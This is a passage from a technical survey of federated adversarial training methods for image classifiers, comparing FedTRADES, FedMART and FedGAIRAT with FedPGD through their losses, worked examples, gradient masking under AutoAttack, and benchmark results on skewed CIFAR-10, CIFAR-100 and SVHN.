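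Testing with PGD alone may overstate these models' robustness. The page also lists later attacks on a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with a weight of 6, whose robust accuracy fell from 56.6% under PGD-20 to 53.1% under AutoAttack. The overestimate can be much larger at low weights. Li and colleagues trained TRADES centrally on CIFAR-100, ten times for each setting. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that only queries the model. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, all ten runs were unstable at a weight of 1, seven at a weight of 3 and none at a weight of 6. One unstable run at a weight of 3 scored 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack, while a stable run with the same settings scored 24.4% and 20.3%.

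Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attack to them. They trace the masking to the KL penalty, which compares two predictions instead of comparing a prediction with a label, so the model can lower the penalty by making the training attack fail. In the unstable run they examined closely, the gradient of the KL term spiked as the trouble began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. A lower learning rate helped only in part. At 0.01, the rate Chen and colleagues use, and with batches of 128, no run was unstable at a penalty weight of 3, but all ten were at a weight of 1. The federated results show no obvious sign of masking, since the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 is nearly the same for FedTRADES as for FedPGD.

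There is little federated evidence on how to set the KL weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, vary a KL weight from 0.5 to 4, but in their own method, DBFAT, which takes the KL target from the global model. DBFAT also applies cross-entropy to attacked images and uses the KL term to protect natural accuracy, so its weight works in the opposite direction from the one in FedTRADES. On Fashion-MNIST, raising it from 0.5 to 4 increased natural accuracy from 61.0% to 81.7% and lowered average robust accuracy over four attacks from 45.3% to 37.4%. These results therefore can't be used to choose a weight for FedTRADES.

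Chen and colleagues do not state the penalty weight they used for FedTRADES. In the 2019 experiments with centralized training, raising the weight from 1 to 5 changed natural accuracy by 5.3 points and robust accuracy by 6.0. On skewed CIFAR-10, FedTRADES and FedPGD differ by less than one point in both natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20, so a different weight could plausibly reverse their order on either measure.

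## FedMART: extra weight on examples the model already gets wrong

In FedMART, every client runs MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which treats clean images that the model misclassifies differently from those it classifies correctly. The FedTRADES penalty has the same form for both. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduced MART for centralized training. The paper starts from the usual definition of an adversarial example as an altered version of an image that the model gets right, which has no clear meaning for an image that the model already gets wrong. Ordinary adversarial training attacks both kinds of image and uses the same loss function for both.

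### The experiment behind MART

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and a bound of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They put the other 13%, about 6,500 images, in one group and an equal number of correctly classified images in a second. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing how they treated only one of the groups, and measured accuracy on the test images under PGD-20.

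| Change in retraining | Effect when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the group clean | Robust accuracy drops sharply | Slight drop |
| Attack it with single-step FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no change | Robust accuracy drops |
| Add a KL penalty to its loss | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

So the misclassified images mattered more. The loss used on them was important, but the strength of the attack was not, since a weak attack worked about as well as a strong one. The first row is also relevant to MixFAT, which chooses images to leave clean without regard to whether the model classifies them correctly.

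The finding is less certain to hold for skewed clients. An image that a network still gets wrong after training on balanced data is probably ambiguous or unusual. On a skewed client, the model may get a typical image wrong because it has seen few others of that class. The experiment does not cover that case.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with misclassified images. Max-margin adversarial training, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues compare with MART, trains on clean versions of these images and uses adversarial versions only of images the model classifies correctly. *A3T* (2022) attributes misclassification to nearby examples of other classes and reduces the influence of misclassified images on the decision boundary, nearly the opposite of what MART does.

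### The loss

Wang and colleagues first write down the errors they want to count. With h(x) for the class that the model predicts and x′ for the attacked image, the quantity to minimise is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h(x_i')\neq y_i] + \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h(x_i')]\cdot \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term counts attacked images that the model gets wrong. The product adds a penalty when the attack changes the prediction on an image that the model already gets wrong when clean. Images that the model gets right when clean don't need this penalty, because the first term already counts an error if the attack changes the answer.

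Like TRADES, MART replaces these counts with smooth quantities. Let p be the prediction on the clean image and q the prediction on the attacked one. The loss on one image is then:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MART}} = -\ln q_y \;-\; \ln\Big(1-\max_{c\neq y} q_c\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy from FedPGD. The second is a margin term, which grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class approaches 1. Wang and colleagues call the two together boosted cross-entropy and argue that attacked images need a stronger classifier than clean ones do. The last term is the KL divergence from TRADES, multiplied by a weight equal to one minus the model's probability for the true class on the clean image. This weight is close to 1 for a badly misclassified image and close to 0 for one classified correctly with confidence.

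*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets the adjustable parameter λ to 6 and cites the original paper for that value. Chen and colleagues give no λ value for FedMART.

One client's update in FedMART looks like this:

```
input: global model θ, the client's own images and labels, weight λ
θ_k ← θ
repeat for E local epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        x' ← result of the ten-step PGD attack from FedPGD
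        p  ← prediction of θ_k on x
        q  ← prediction of θ_k on x'
        m  ← the most likely wrong class in q
        loss ← mean of −ln q_y − ln(1 − q_m) + λ · (1 − p_y) · KL(p ‖ q)
        θ_k ← θ_k − η · gradient of loss with respect to θ_k
send θ_k to the server
```

As in FedPGD, the attack raises the cross-entropy with the label, so it never selects a perturbation merely for changing the prediction. An update takes about as much computation as in FedTRADES.

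### The loss on the two example images

With λ = 5, the invented example gives these values:

| Image | Cross-entropy | Margin term | Weighted KL term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.92 |
| Minority class | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.15 | 4.76 |

Boosted cross-entropy makes up 84% of the loss on the majority-class image and 97% on the minority-class image. The KL term is the only part with an explicit weight for misclassified images, but it is twice as large on the majority-class image, which the model gets right. Its weight is three times as high on the minority-class image (0.9 against 0.3), but the divergence there is six times smaller. Setting λ to 6 changes the total losses only to 1.98 and 4.79.

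The minority-class image's loss is 2.5 times the majority-class image's, compared with 3.3 times in FedPGD. The gradients show the same pattern. The next table shows how strongly each method raises (+) or lowers (−) the true class's score on the clean and attacked versions of each image, with weights of 6 for FedTRADES and 5 for FedMART.

| Method | Majority, clean | Majority, attacked | Minority, clean | Minority, attacked |
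|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 0 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.95 |
| FedTRADES | −1.17 | +1.80 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| FedMART | −0.15 | +1.45 | −0.28 | +1.38 |

On attacked images, FedPGD pushes the model toward the true class 1.6 times as strongly for the minority-class image as for the majority-class image, while FedMART pushes about equally for both. So in this example, FedMART gives the misclassified minority-class image a larger loss than FedPGD does, but a smaller share of the training signal.

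The margin term is part of the reason. It doubles the downward push on the most likely wrong class and spreads an upward push, equal to the added downward push, over all the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities. On the minority-class image, the added push is 0.80. The true class has a probability of 0.05 and gets only 0.20 of the upward push, while the remaining wrong class has a probability of 0.15 and gets 0.60.

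### No cross-entropy on clean images

Unlike TRADES, MART does not apply cross-entropy to the clean image, so no part of its loss directly trains natural accuracy. The clean prediction appears only in the KL divergence and in the factor 1 − p_y. That factor shrinks as the clean probability of the true class rises, which pushes the probability up with a strength of 0.22 on the majority-class image and 0.02 on the minority-class image. The divergence pushes it down, as in FedTRADES, with strengths of 0.37 and 0.30, so both clean entries for FedMART are negative.

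Natural accuracy therefore has to come from training on attacked images. Each attacked image is within 8/255 of its original, so much of what the model learns carries over to clean images. In centralized training with large networks, the missing term seems to lower natural accuracy only slightly. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-10 models from 17 defences, all using variants of a wide residual network. Natural accuracy was 83.6% for MART, 84.9% for TRADES and 87.3% for standard PGD training.

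FedMART scored far below FedPGD on a small network in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues. Its lack of a clean cross-entropy term can't explain this on its own, because FedPGD lacks one too. Any explanation has to involve something MART adds: the margin term, the KL term or the larger gradients that result.

### Why a small network on a skewed client might struggle

Limited network capacity is one possible explanation for FedMART's weaker results. Wang and colleagues justify the boosted loss by the need for a stronger classifier, and they cite earlier work showing that robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues ran most of their federated experiments on the small convolutional network from the original FedAvg paper, but they also tried two larger networks. FedMART's natural accuracy was 22 points below FedPGD's on the small network, 19 points below on VGG-8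 and 13 points below on ResNet-18. Under PGD-20, FedMART went from 8 points behind on the small network to 3 points ahead on ResNet-18. These results fit the capacity explanation, though the reversal is partly due to FedPGD's robust accuracy being five points lower on ResNet-18 than on VGG-8.

The margin term could also be especially harmful on a client with few classes. Suppose a client has many cat images and no dog images. At the start of a round the global model still recognises dogs, and an attack on a cat image will often make "dog" the most likely wrong class. FedPGD lowers the dog score in proportion to its probability, FedMART lowers it twice as strongly, and the client has no dog images to counteract this. A small network probably has fewer features that separate the two animals, so lowering the dog score on cat images is more likely to lower it on dog images too. The effect may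 not last, because once another class becomes the most likely wrong class, the margin term starts to raise the dog score slightly.

A simpler possibility is that FedMART takes larger training steps. On the attacked majority-class image, its push on the true class is 2.4 times as strong as FedPGD's, and Chen and colleagues describe a single learning rate for all their experiments. FedMART's local models may therefore move further from the global model, and from each other, before the server averages them.

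Finally, the factor 1 − p_y singles out hard images only if the model gets most images right. In the experiment that motivated MART, the network misclassified 13% of its training images. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Chen and colleagues, FedMART's global model misclassified about three quarters of the clean test images. If the local models do nearly as badly during training, the factor is high for most images, and the KL term becomes a general penalty on predictions that change under attack. TRADES combines that penalty with cross-entropy on clean images, which FedMART lacks.

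The published results don't show how much of the problem comes from label skew. Calibrating the loss for class frequencies almost doubles FedMART's natural accuracy but leaves it 15 points behind FedPGD with the same correction, which suggests that skew is only part of the cause. The gap also doesn't shrink steadily as the data becomes more even. FedMART trails FedPGD in natural accuracy by 17, 21, 14 and 15 points as the Dirichlet parameter rises from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Results on IID data would help most, but the IID comparison by Chen and colleagues doesn't include FedMART.

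No published experiment has isolated the cause. Removing the margin term and the KL term one at a time, on both a small and a large network, would show which term is responsible. Repeating the runs on IID data would separate the effects of skew and capacity, and a run with a lower learning rate would test the step-size explanation.

### MART under stronger attacks

FedMART's robust accuracy may also be overstated, because PGD tends to overestimate MART's robustness. Ma and colleagues attacked their centralized models with AutoAttack and with PGD (100 steps, five restarts), using a perturbation bound of 8/255.

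| Centralized method | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 45.3% | 44.5% | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 52.5% | 2.4 |
| MART | 55.8% | 50.9% | 4.9 |

MART is slightly ahead of TRADES under PGD but 1.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The CW attack does not reveal this weakness either, since MART scored 56.1% under it. The models came from different sources, so small differences between methods may reflect other training choices, but each model's drop from PGD to AutoAttack does not depend on comparing methods.

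Ma and colleagues study one cause of such overestimates. The CW loss combines the highest wrong-class score with the true-class score, and if the gradient of one dominates, it can steer the attack away from a perturbation that would have worked. They measured a high imbalance of this kind in MART, but they do not count MART among the six clearly susceptible models, because its accuracy under their own attack, which targets the two scores separately, was only 1.4 points lower than under the best existing single attack.

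They name label smoothing, which trains a model to spread probability evenly over the wrong classes, as a major cause of imbalance. MART's margin term also tends to even out the wrong classes, since it lowers the strongest one and raises the others. This might explain the imbalance in MART, but they did not test it.

In the federated results of Chen and colleagues, the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack on skewed CIFAR-10 is 3.7 points for FedMART and 4.3 for FedPGD, so PGD-20 does not seem to overstate FedMART's robustness more than FedPGD's there. MART's high score in the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues is harder to trust because they tested it on clients with PGD-20 and CW but not with AutoAttack. In the centralized tests, MART lost four points more than standard PGD training when AutoAttack replaced PGD. The same difference in the benchmark would erase MART's 3.7-point lead over FedPGD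 under PGD-20.

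## FedGAIRAT: extra weight on examples close to the decision boundary

FedGAIRAT uses the FedPGD loss but multiplies each image's loss by a weight that depends on how quickly the attack succeeds. Every client runs GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed for centralized training in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*.

GAIRAT is motivated by limited network capacity. Networks that easily fit every clean CIFAR-10 training image failed to reach zero error on the attacked versions in 100 epochs. As training continues, the network classifies more of the attacked images correctly, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that these outweigh the few it still gets wrong. The result is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy rises on training images but falls on test images. GAIRAT therefore gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Cross-entropy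 already gives harder images larger losses, but the researchers argue that these differences shrink in adversarial training because the model learns to prevent large losses on attacked images.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by κ, the smallest number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it. The client finds κ during the K-step attack with almost no extra computation. Before each step, it adds one to κ if the model still classifies the current version of the image correctly. An image that the model misclassifies when clean normally has κ = 0, and an image that resists the whole attack has κ = K.

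κ is only a rough measure of distance to the decision boundary. With steps of 2/255, PGD can reach the perturbation bound in four steps, so an image with κ = 6 is not 12/255 from the boundary. Above four, κ mostly reflects how long PGD has to search within the bound. κ also doesn't distinguish images the model narrowly misclassifies from those it misclassifies by a wide margin, since both have κ = 0.

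The weight falls as κ rises:

$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With K = 10 and λ = 0, it works like a soft switch around the fifth step:

| κ | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ω | at least 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | below 0.003 |

Setting λ to −1 moves the switch one step earlier. An infinite λ gives every image the same weight, as in FedPGD. In the centralized experiments, a smaller λ raised accuracy under PGD-20 but lowered natural accuracy.

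The client divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, so only the relative weights within a batch matter. A client with mostly difficult images therefore gains no extra influence on the global model.

Early in training, a model's κ values give little information about the final boundary, so GAIRAT can begin with a burn-in period in which all weights are equal. For their main test on a wide residual network, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0 and a burn-in of 60 out of 120 epochs. The weighting began when the learning rate first dropped.

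### The local update

```
input: global model θ, the client's own images and labels, shift λ
θ_k ← θ
repeat for E local epochs:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        x' ← x, and κ ← 0 for every image
        repeat 10 times:
            κ ← κ + 1 for each image whose x' is still classified correctly
            g  ← gradient of L(θ_k, x', y) with respect to x'
            x' ← x' + (2/255) · sign(g)
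            x' ← clip every value of x' to within 8/255 of x
        ω ← (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/10))) / 2, or 1 during burn-in
        ω ← ω divided by the sum of ω over the batch
        θ_k ← θ_k − η · gradient of the sum of ω · L(θ_k, x', y)
send θ_k to the server
```

The attack runs for all ten steps even if it succeeds earlier, and its forward passes already produce the predictions used to compute κ. FedGAIRAT therefore takes about as much computation as FedPGD.

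Chen and colleagues don't specify λ or a burn-in period for FedGAIRAT. The centralized schedule doesn't apply directly because they describe a single learning rate for all 150 rounds, with no drop at which to start the weighting.

### The loss on the two example images

Suppose the attack on the majority-class image first succeeds at step 6, so κ = 6. The model already misclassifies the clean minority-class image, so κ = 0. With K = 10 and λ = 0, a batch of these two images gives:

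| Image | κ | Weight | Share of total weight | Cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 6 | 0.12 | 11% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Minority class | 0 | 1.00 | 89% | 3.00 | 2.68 |

In FedGAIRAT, the minority-class image contributes 27 times as much to the loss as the majority-class image, compared with 3.3 times in FedPGD. The gradient of its loss with respect to the true class's score is 13 times as large, compared with 1.6 times in FedPGD.

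### Does the weighting balance the classes?

GAIRAT's weight does not depend on an image's class. Under label skew, a local model tends to classify its majority classes confidently and misclassify its minority classes, so minority-class images should more often be near or past the boundary. The weighting would then partly balance the classes. This is an inference from the formula, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

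In Shah and colleagues' fixed split with five clients, minority classes make up 800 of a client's 10,000 images. If every image resembled its counterpart in the example, FedGAIRAT would give that 8% of the images 42% of the weight. The ratio of pushes on the true class between one majority class and one minority class would be about 3.5 to 1, down from 29 to 1 in FedPGD.

Real majority classes also contain difficult images, which reduce the minority classes' share of the weight. If a fifth of the majority-class images had κ = 0 and the rest had κ = 6, that share would drop to 23%. This is still almost three times the minority classes' share of the images, but most of the extra weight would go to difficult majority-class images.

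Some evidence from balanced data supports the link between vulnerability and class. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a different weighting formula that also favours images that are easy to attack, and the most vulnerable class ended up with the largest weight. However, if class balancing were the main benefit in federated training, FedGAIRAT's lead over FedPGD in natural accuracy should grow with the skew, but it falls from 4.5 points at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3 to 3.3 points at the more skewed 0.05.

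Weighting cannot help with a class that the client does not hold, because there are no images of that class to weight. It might even make the model forget that class faster. If a client has cat images but no dog images, the cat images closest to the dog boundary get large weights, and those images probably lower the dog score the most.

A direct test would be to rescale FedGAIRAT's weights so that each class keeps the total weight it has in FedPGD, while weights still vary between images within a class. If FedGAIRAT's advantage disappeared, class balancing would be the likely source. Another test would be to add the calibrated loss to FedGAIRAT, since the two corrections should overlap if both balance the classes. Chen and colleagues combined that loss with MixFAT, FedPGD, FedTRADES and FedMART, but not with FedGAIRAT.

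### How the weight differs from MART's

MART also gives difficult images more weight, but its factor, 1 − p_y, depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true class of the clean image, while κ depends on how the attack proceeds. Two clean images with a true-class probability of 0.7 get the same factor in MART, even if the model misclassifies one after two attack steps and the other after nine. But MART's factor varies continuously, while κ has only eleven possible values when K = 10.

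The larger difference is that MART weights only the KL term, which is a small part of the loss on both example images, while GAIRAT weights the whole loss. A small weight in GAIRAT therefore nearly removes an image from training. In the example, MART pushes the model towards the true class about equally hard on both attacked images, but GAIRAT gives almost no weight to the majority-class image.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried the GAIRAT weight on two terms of MART's loss. Using it in place of 1 − p_y on the KL term had little effect. Applying it to the cross-entropy on attacked images, in a variant called GAIR-MART, improved robust accuracy under PGD-20. So the choice of term mattered more there than the choice of difficulty measure. DBFAT, discussed earlier for its KL target, uses a related weighting on clients.

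### Weak results under stronger attacks

GAIRAT's reputation comes largely from PGD tests. On a wide residual network, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured 57.8% accuracy under PGD-20 for GAIRAT and 52.0% for standard PGD training. Researchers who used other attacks found that GAIRAT was the less robust of the two. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) multiplied the model's logits (its class scores before the softmax) by a positive number before computing the PGD gradients. This cut the accuracy of a GAIRAT model trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%, below standard adversarial training.

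Two later papers that share co-authors with the GAIRAT paper confirm the weakness on CIFAR-10: *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

| Test and network | Centralized method | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Standard PGD training | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
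| | GAIRAT | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Standard PGD training | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| | GAIRAT | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, WRN-32-10 | Standard PGD training | 49.4% | 53.4% | 48.5% |
| | GAIRAT | 58.7% | 45.6% | 40.3% |

GAIRAT scores 5 to 9 points higher under PGD but 8 to 16 points lower under AutoAttack. Gao and colleagues found a gap of only 1.6 points under AutoAttack on a WRN-32-10, but they list the same 44.63% for GAIRAT under both CW and AutoAttack, which may be a copying error.

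In their conclusion, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, and argue that nobody can expect training on one attack to protect against every other. But standard PGD training also uses one attack, and in the ResNet-18 test by Gao and colleagues its accuracy was less than 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's was 24 points lower.

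The GAIRAT paper reports 59.6% under AutoAttack for a different method, GAIR-RST. According to the code page of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, that model was trained on 500,000 additional images. Its loss also includes examples from a CW attack, which get more weight as the PGD examples get less. RST, the original method without this reweighting, scored 59.5%.

### How reweighting can cause this

The simplest explanation is that GAIRAT gives most training images too little weight. Gao and colleagues found that about four fifths of them had weights below 0.2 in a GAIRAT model. Those images are safe from the attack used in training, but not necessarily from others. Gao and colleagues also ranked the training images by vulnerability, and the most vulnerable fifth under PGD largely differed from the most vulnerable fifth under CW. GAIRAT can therefore stop training on an image that is still easy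 to attack with CW.

A high κ may also reflect a failed search for an adversarial example. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe an image on which 50 steps of PGD failed because the attack got stuck after about 14. A version of PGD with momentum and better step sizes fooled the model at step 15. The maximum κ is also ambiguous, because an image that first fools the model at step 10 gets the same count as one that never does.

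The training step treats the weight as a constant, so it doesn't directly reward the model for slowing the attack down. But if PGD slows down on an image for any reason, that image's weight drops and training no longer corrects the model on it. Gradient masking can then persist because the images it affects look safe.

Low confidence could explain why rescaling the logits helps an attacker. When GAIRAT stops training on an image, nothing pushes the model to become more certain about it. The cross-entropy gradient pushes up the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, so with the clean majority-class prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the class at 0.2 gets two thirds of the push. Multiplying the logits by 5 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises that share to 97%, so the attack moves the image toward the nearest boundary instead of splitting the push between both wrong classes.

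Tests against each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately also suggest gradient masking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), GAIRAT resisted the improved PGD attack that uses the cross-entropy gradient, but its accuracy fell sharply under the other three.

GAIRAT's weighting lowers AutoAttack accuracy less in variants that keep training on every image. On ResNet-18, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy 9 to 12 points lower for GAIRAT than for standard PGD training, depending on the run. Adding the GAIRAT weight lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points for TRADES and 2.4 for MART. Both variants leave the KL term at its usual strength, so images with a high κ still contribute to training. This fits the explanation that GAIRAT loses accuracy by neglecting those images.

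A better measure of distance to the decision boundary also helps. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced κ with the gap between the probabilities of the true class and the most probable wrong class, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 44.2%. That recovered most of the lost accuracy but was still below the 44.9% of standard PGD training.

The collapse does not appear in the federated results of Chen and colleagues. On skewed CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by 5.2 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack for FedGAIRAT and by 4.3 for FedPGD. One possible reason is that FedGAIRAT's global model is weaker, with only 27% accuracy on test images under PGD-20, and fewer training images therefore reach a high κ and receive little weight. If so, the problem could grow as federated models improve.

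## The four methods side by side on skewed labels

The only known benchmark that compares all four methods on the same skewed data is the one Chen and colleagues built to test CalFAT. FedGAIRAT comes first in most of the tests with five clients, and FedMART usually comes last. The order changes with the attack, the number of clients and the network, and some published figures contradict each other.

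### The test conditions

The standard test uses the settings described earlier, with five clients, 150 rounds, one local epoch per round, the small network from the FedAvg paper and a bound of 8/255. Chen and colleagues show how the Dirichlet split with β = 0.1 divided CIFAR-10:

| Client | Images | Weight in the average | Classes with over 1,000 images | Classes with no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
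| 1 | 4,418 | 8.8% | ships, airplanes | 2 |
| 2 | 14,309 | 28.6% | cats, frogs, cars | 5 |
| 3 | 12,312 | 24.6% | airplanes, ships, dogs, horses | 5 |
| 4 | 7,479 | 15.0% | trucks, horses | 1 |
| 5 | 11,482 | 23.0% | deer, birds, dogs | 5 |

Of the 50 client-class pairs, 18 have no images. Client 5 holds all 5,000 deer images, so the other four clients, which together have 77% of the averaging weight, lower the deer score on their own images in every round. Client 2 has more than three times the weight of client 1, so the global model may also be biased towards cats, frogs and cars.

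### Natural accuracy and PGD-20 on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues also tested FedPGD and FedTRADES on IID data, which gives a sense of how much the skew matters.

| Method | Natural, IID | PGD-20, IID | Natural, skewed | PGD-20, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 75.89% | 42.16% | 46.96% | 26.74% |
| FedTRADES | 74.29% | 44.35% | 46.06% | 26.31% |
| FedMART | not tested | not tested | 25.67% | 18.10% |
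| FedGAIRAT | not tested | not tested | 48.42% | 27.20% |

Skewed labels lower FedPGD's natural accuracy by 29 points and its accuracy under PGD-20 by 15. FedTRADES loses 28 and 18 points, respectively. On the skewed data, FedPGD, FedTRADES and FedGAIRAT are within 2.4 points of each other in natural accuracy and within 0.9 points under PGD-20, so the choice among these three affects accuracy far less here than the skew does.

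The loss of robust accuracy comes from images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. FedPGD's natural error rises from 24% on IID data to 53% on skewed data, while the gap between its natural and PGD-20 accuracy, a rough measure of the boundary error, shrinks from 34 points to 20. Its PGD-20 accuracy is 56% of its natural accuracy on IID data and 57% on skewed data, so skew doesn't seem to make its correct answers more vulnerable to attack. FedMART has the highest ratio of the four, at 71%, but it classifies only a quarter of the clean images correctly.

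### AutoAttack and other datasets

FedGAIRAT's lead on CIFAR-10 disappears under AutoAttack. The next table gives natural, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy, in that order, for three datasets. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits. These scores come from the first version of the paper, whose natural and PGD-20 scores on CIFAR-10 differ from the final ones above by at most 0.25 points.

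| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 47.2 / 26.5 / 22.8 | 34.1 / 14.7 / 10.8 | 19.5 / 19.5 / 13.7 |
| FedTRADES | 46.1 / 26.3 / 21.6 | 29.4 / 14.2 / 9.6 | 56.8 / 35.0 / 30.6 |
| FedMART | 25.7 / 18.2 / 14.3 | 19.9 / 12.8 / 8.7 | 19.8 / 19.8 / 14.6 |
| FedGAIRAT | 48.3 / 27.3 / 21.9 | 35.2 / 14.9 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 36.6 / 32.5 |

On both CIFAR datasets, FedGAIRAT has the highest natural and PGD-20 accuracy of the four, and FedPGD has the highest AutoAttack accuracy. Under AutoAttack, FedPGD leads FedGAIRAT by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-10 lead shrinks to about 0.4 points in the final version of the paper. Centralized tests of GAIRAT showed a much larger reversal between PGD and AutoAttack in the same direction.

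The fourth dataset contains photographs from 12 ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The clients train AlexNet, an older and larger network, on this dataset. Chen and colleagues found the lowest scores on this dataset and CIFAR-100, and suggest that having more classes makes federated training harder. That is plausible for CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet subset has only two more classes than CIFAR-10, so the different network and larger images could matter more there.

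### Failed training on SVHN

FedPGD and FedMART score just under 20% on SVHN, and their accuracy is practically the same with and without a PGD attack. Their FGSM, BIM and CW scores are also within 0.02 points of their natural accuracy. A model that gives every image the same answer would produce this pattern, but a robust model normally would not. According to the label counts in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the digit 1 makes up about 20% of the 26,032 test images. A model that always answers "1" would score about 20%, and no perturbation could change its answer.

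The AutoAttack scores don't quite fit, because a model that always predicted "1" would score about 20% there too, but FedPGD falls to 13.7% and FedMART to 14.6%. Perhaps the models predict "1" for almost every image, but their outputs still vary slightly with the input, and only AutoAttack finds the perturbations that change the prediction. An error in the AutoAttack evaluation is also possible. Counting how often each model predicts each digit would show whether training failed.

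Centralized training can also fail on SVHN, so skewed clients are not necessary for such failures, though they may make them more likely. In *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021), training with a constant perturbation step size failed, and several methods got stuck at about 23% accuracy. Increasing the step size gradually over the first five epochs fixed this. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024), which instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, describes a similar collapse on SVHN when that limit was 0.5 or more.

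The losses suggest why FedTRADES might escape. Take a linear model with two equally common classes, labels y of +1 and −1, and the score w·x for an image x. When all weights are zero, the model gives every image the same answer. Let m be the average of yx over the training images, which measures how strongly each input value points to the class. For small weights, the two losses change by approximately:

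$$\text{FedPGD: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{FedTRADES: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot m+\tfrac{\beta}{8}\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and β is the KL weight. In FedPGD, the penalty for being attackable grows in proportion to the weights, as does the benefit. If ε is larger than every entry of m, any small step away from zero weights raises the loss, and training can get stuck at a constant prediction. In FedTRADES, the penalty grows with the square of the weights, so the benefit is always larger when the weights are small enough. FedMART also applies cross-entropy to attacked images and has the same weakness as FedPGD. MixFAT only multiplies the penalty by the share of attacked images, and it also scored 19.6% on SVHN.

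FedGAIRAT could escape predicting a single class for a different reason. If a model always predicts "1", images of the digit 1 stay correctly classified through all ten attack steps and get almost no weight, while every other image gets full weight. Minimizing the loss then moves the model away from predicting "1". Both explanations are inferences from the formulas, and a deep network may behave differently.

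If training did fail, the 37-point gap in natural accuracy between FedPGD and FedTRADES on SVHN is a poor measure of how well the two losses work once the model starts learning. A fairer comparison would run FedPGD with a small perturbation bound at first and increase it during training.

### More and less skew

Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other values of the Dirichlet parameter. Each cell again gives natural, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy.

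| Method | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 47.1 / 25.0 / 21.3 | 52.2 / 28.6 / 24.9 | 56.1 / 28.3 / 23.6 |
| FedTRADES | 40.2 / 25.0 / 20.2 | 48.5 / 28.7 / 24.2 | 54.3 / 29.3 / 23.9 |
| FedMART | 29.8 / 21.4 / 17.9 | 38.4 / 27.0 / 21.9 | 41.0 / 27.8 / 22.2 |
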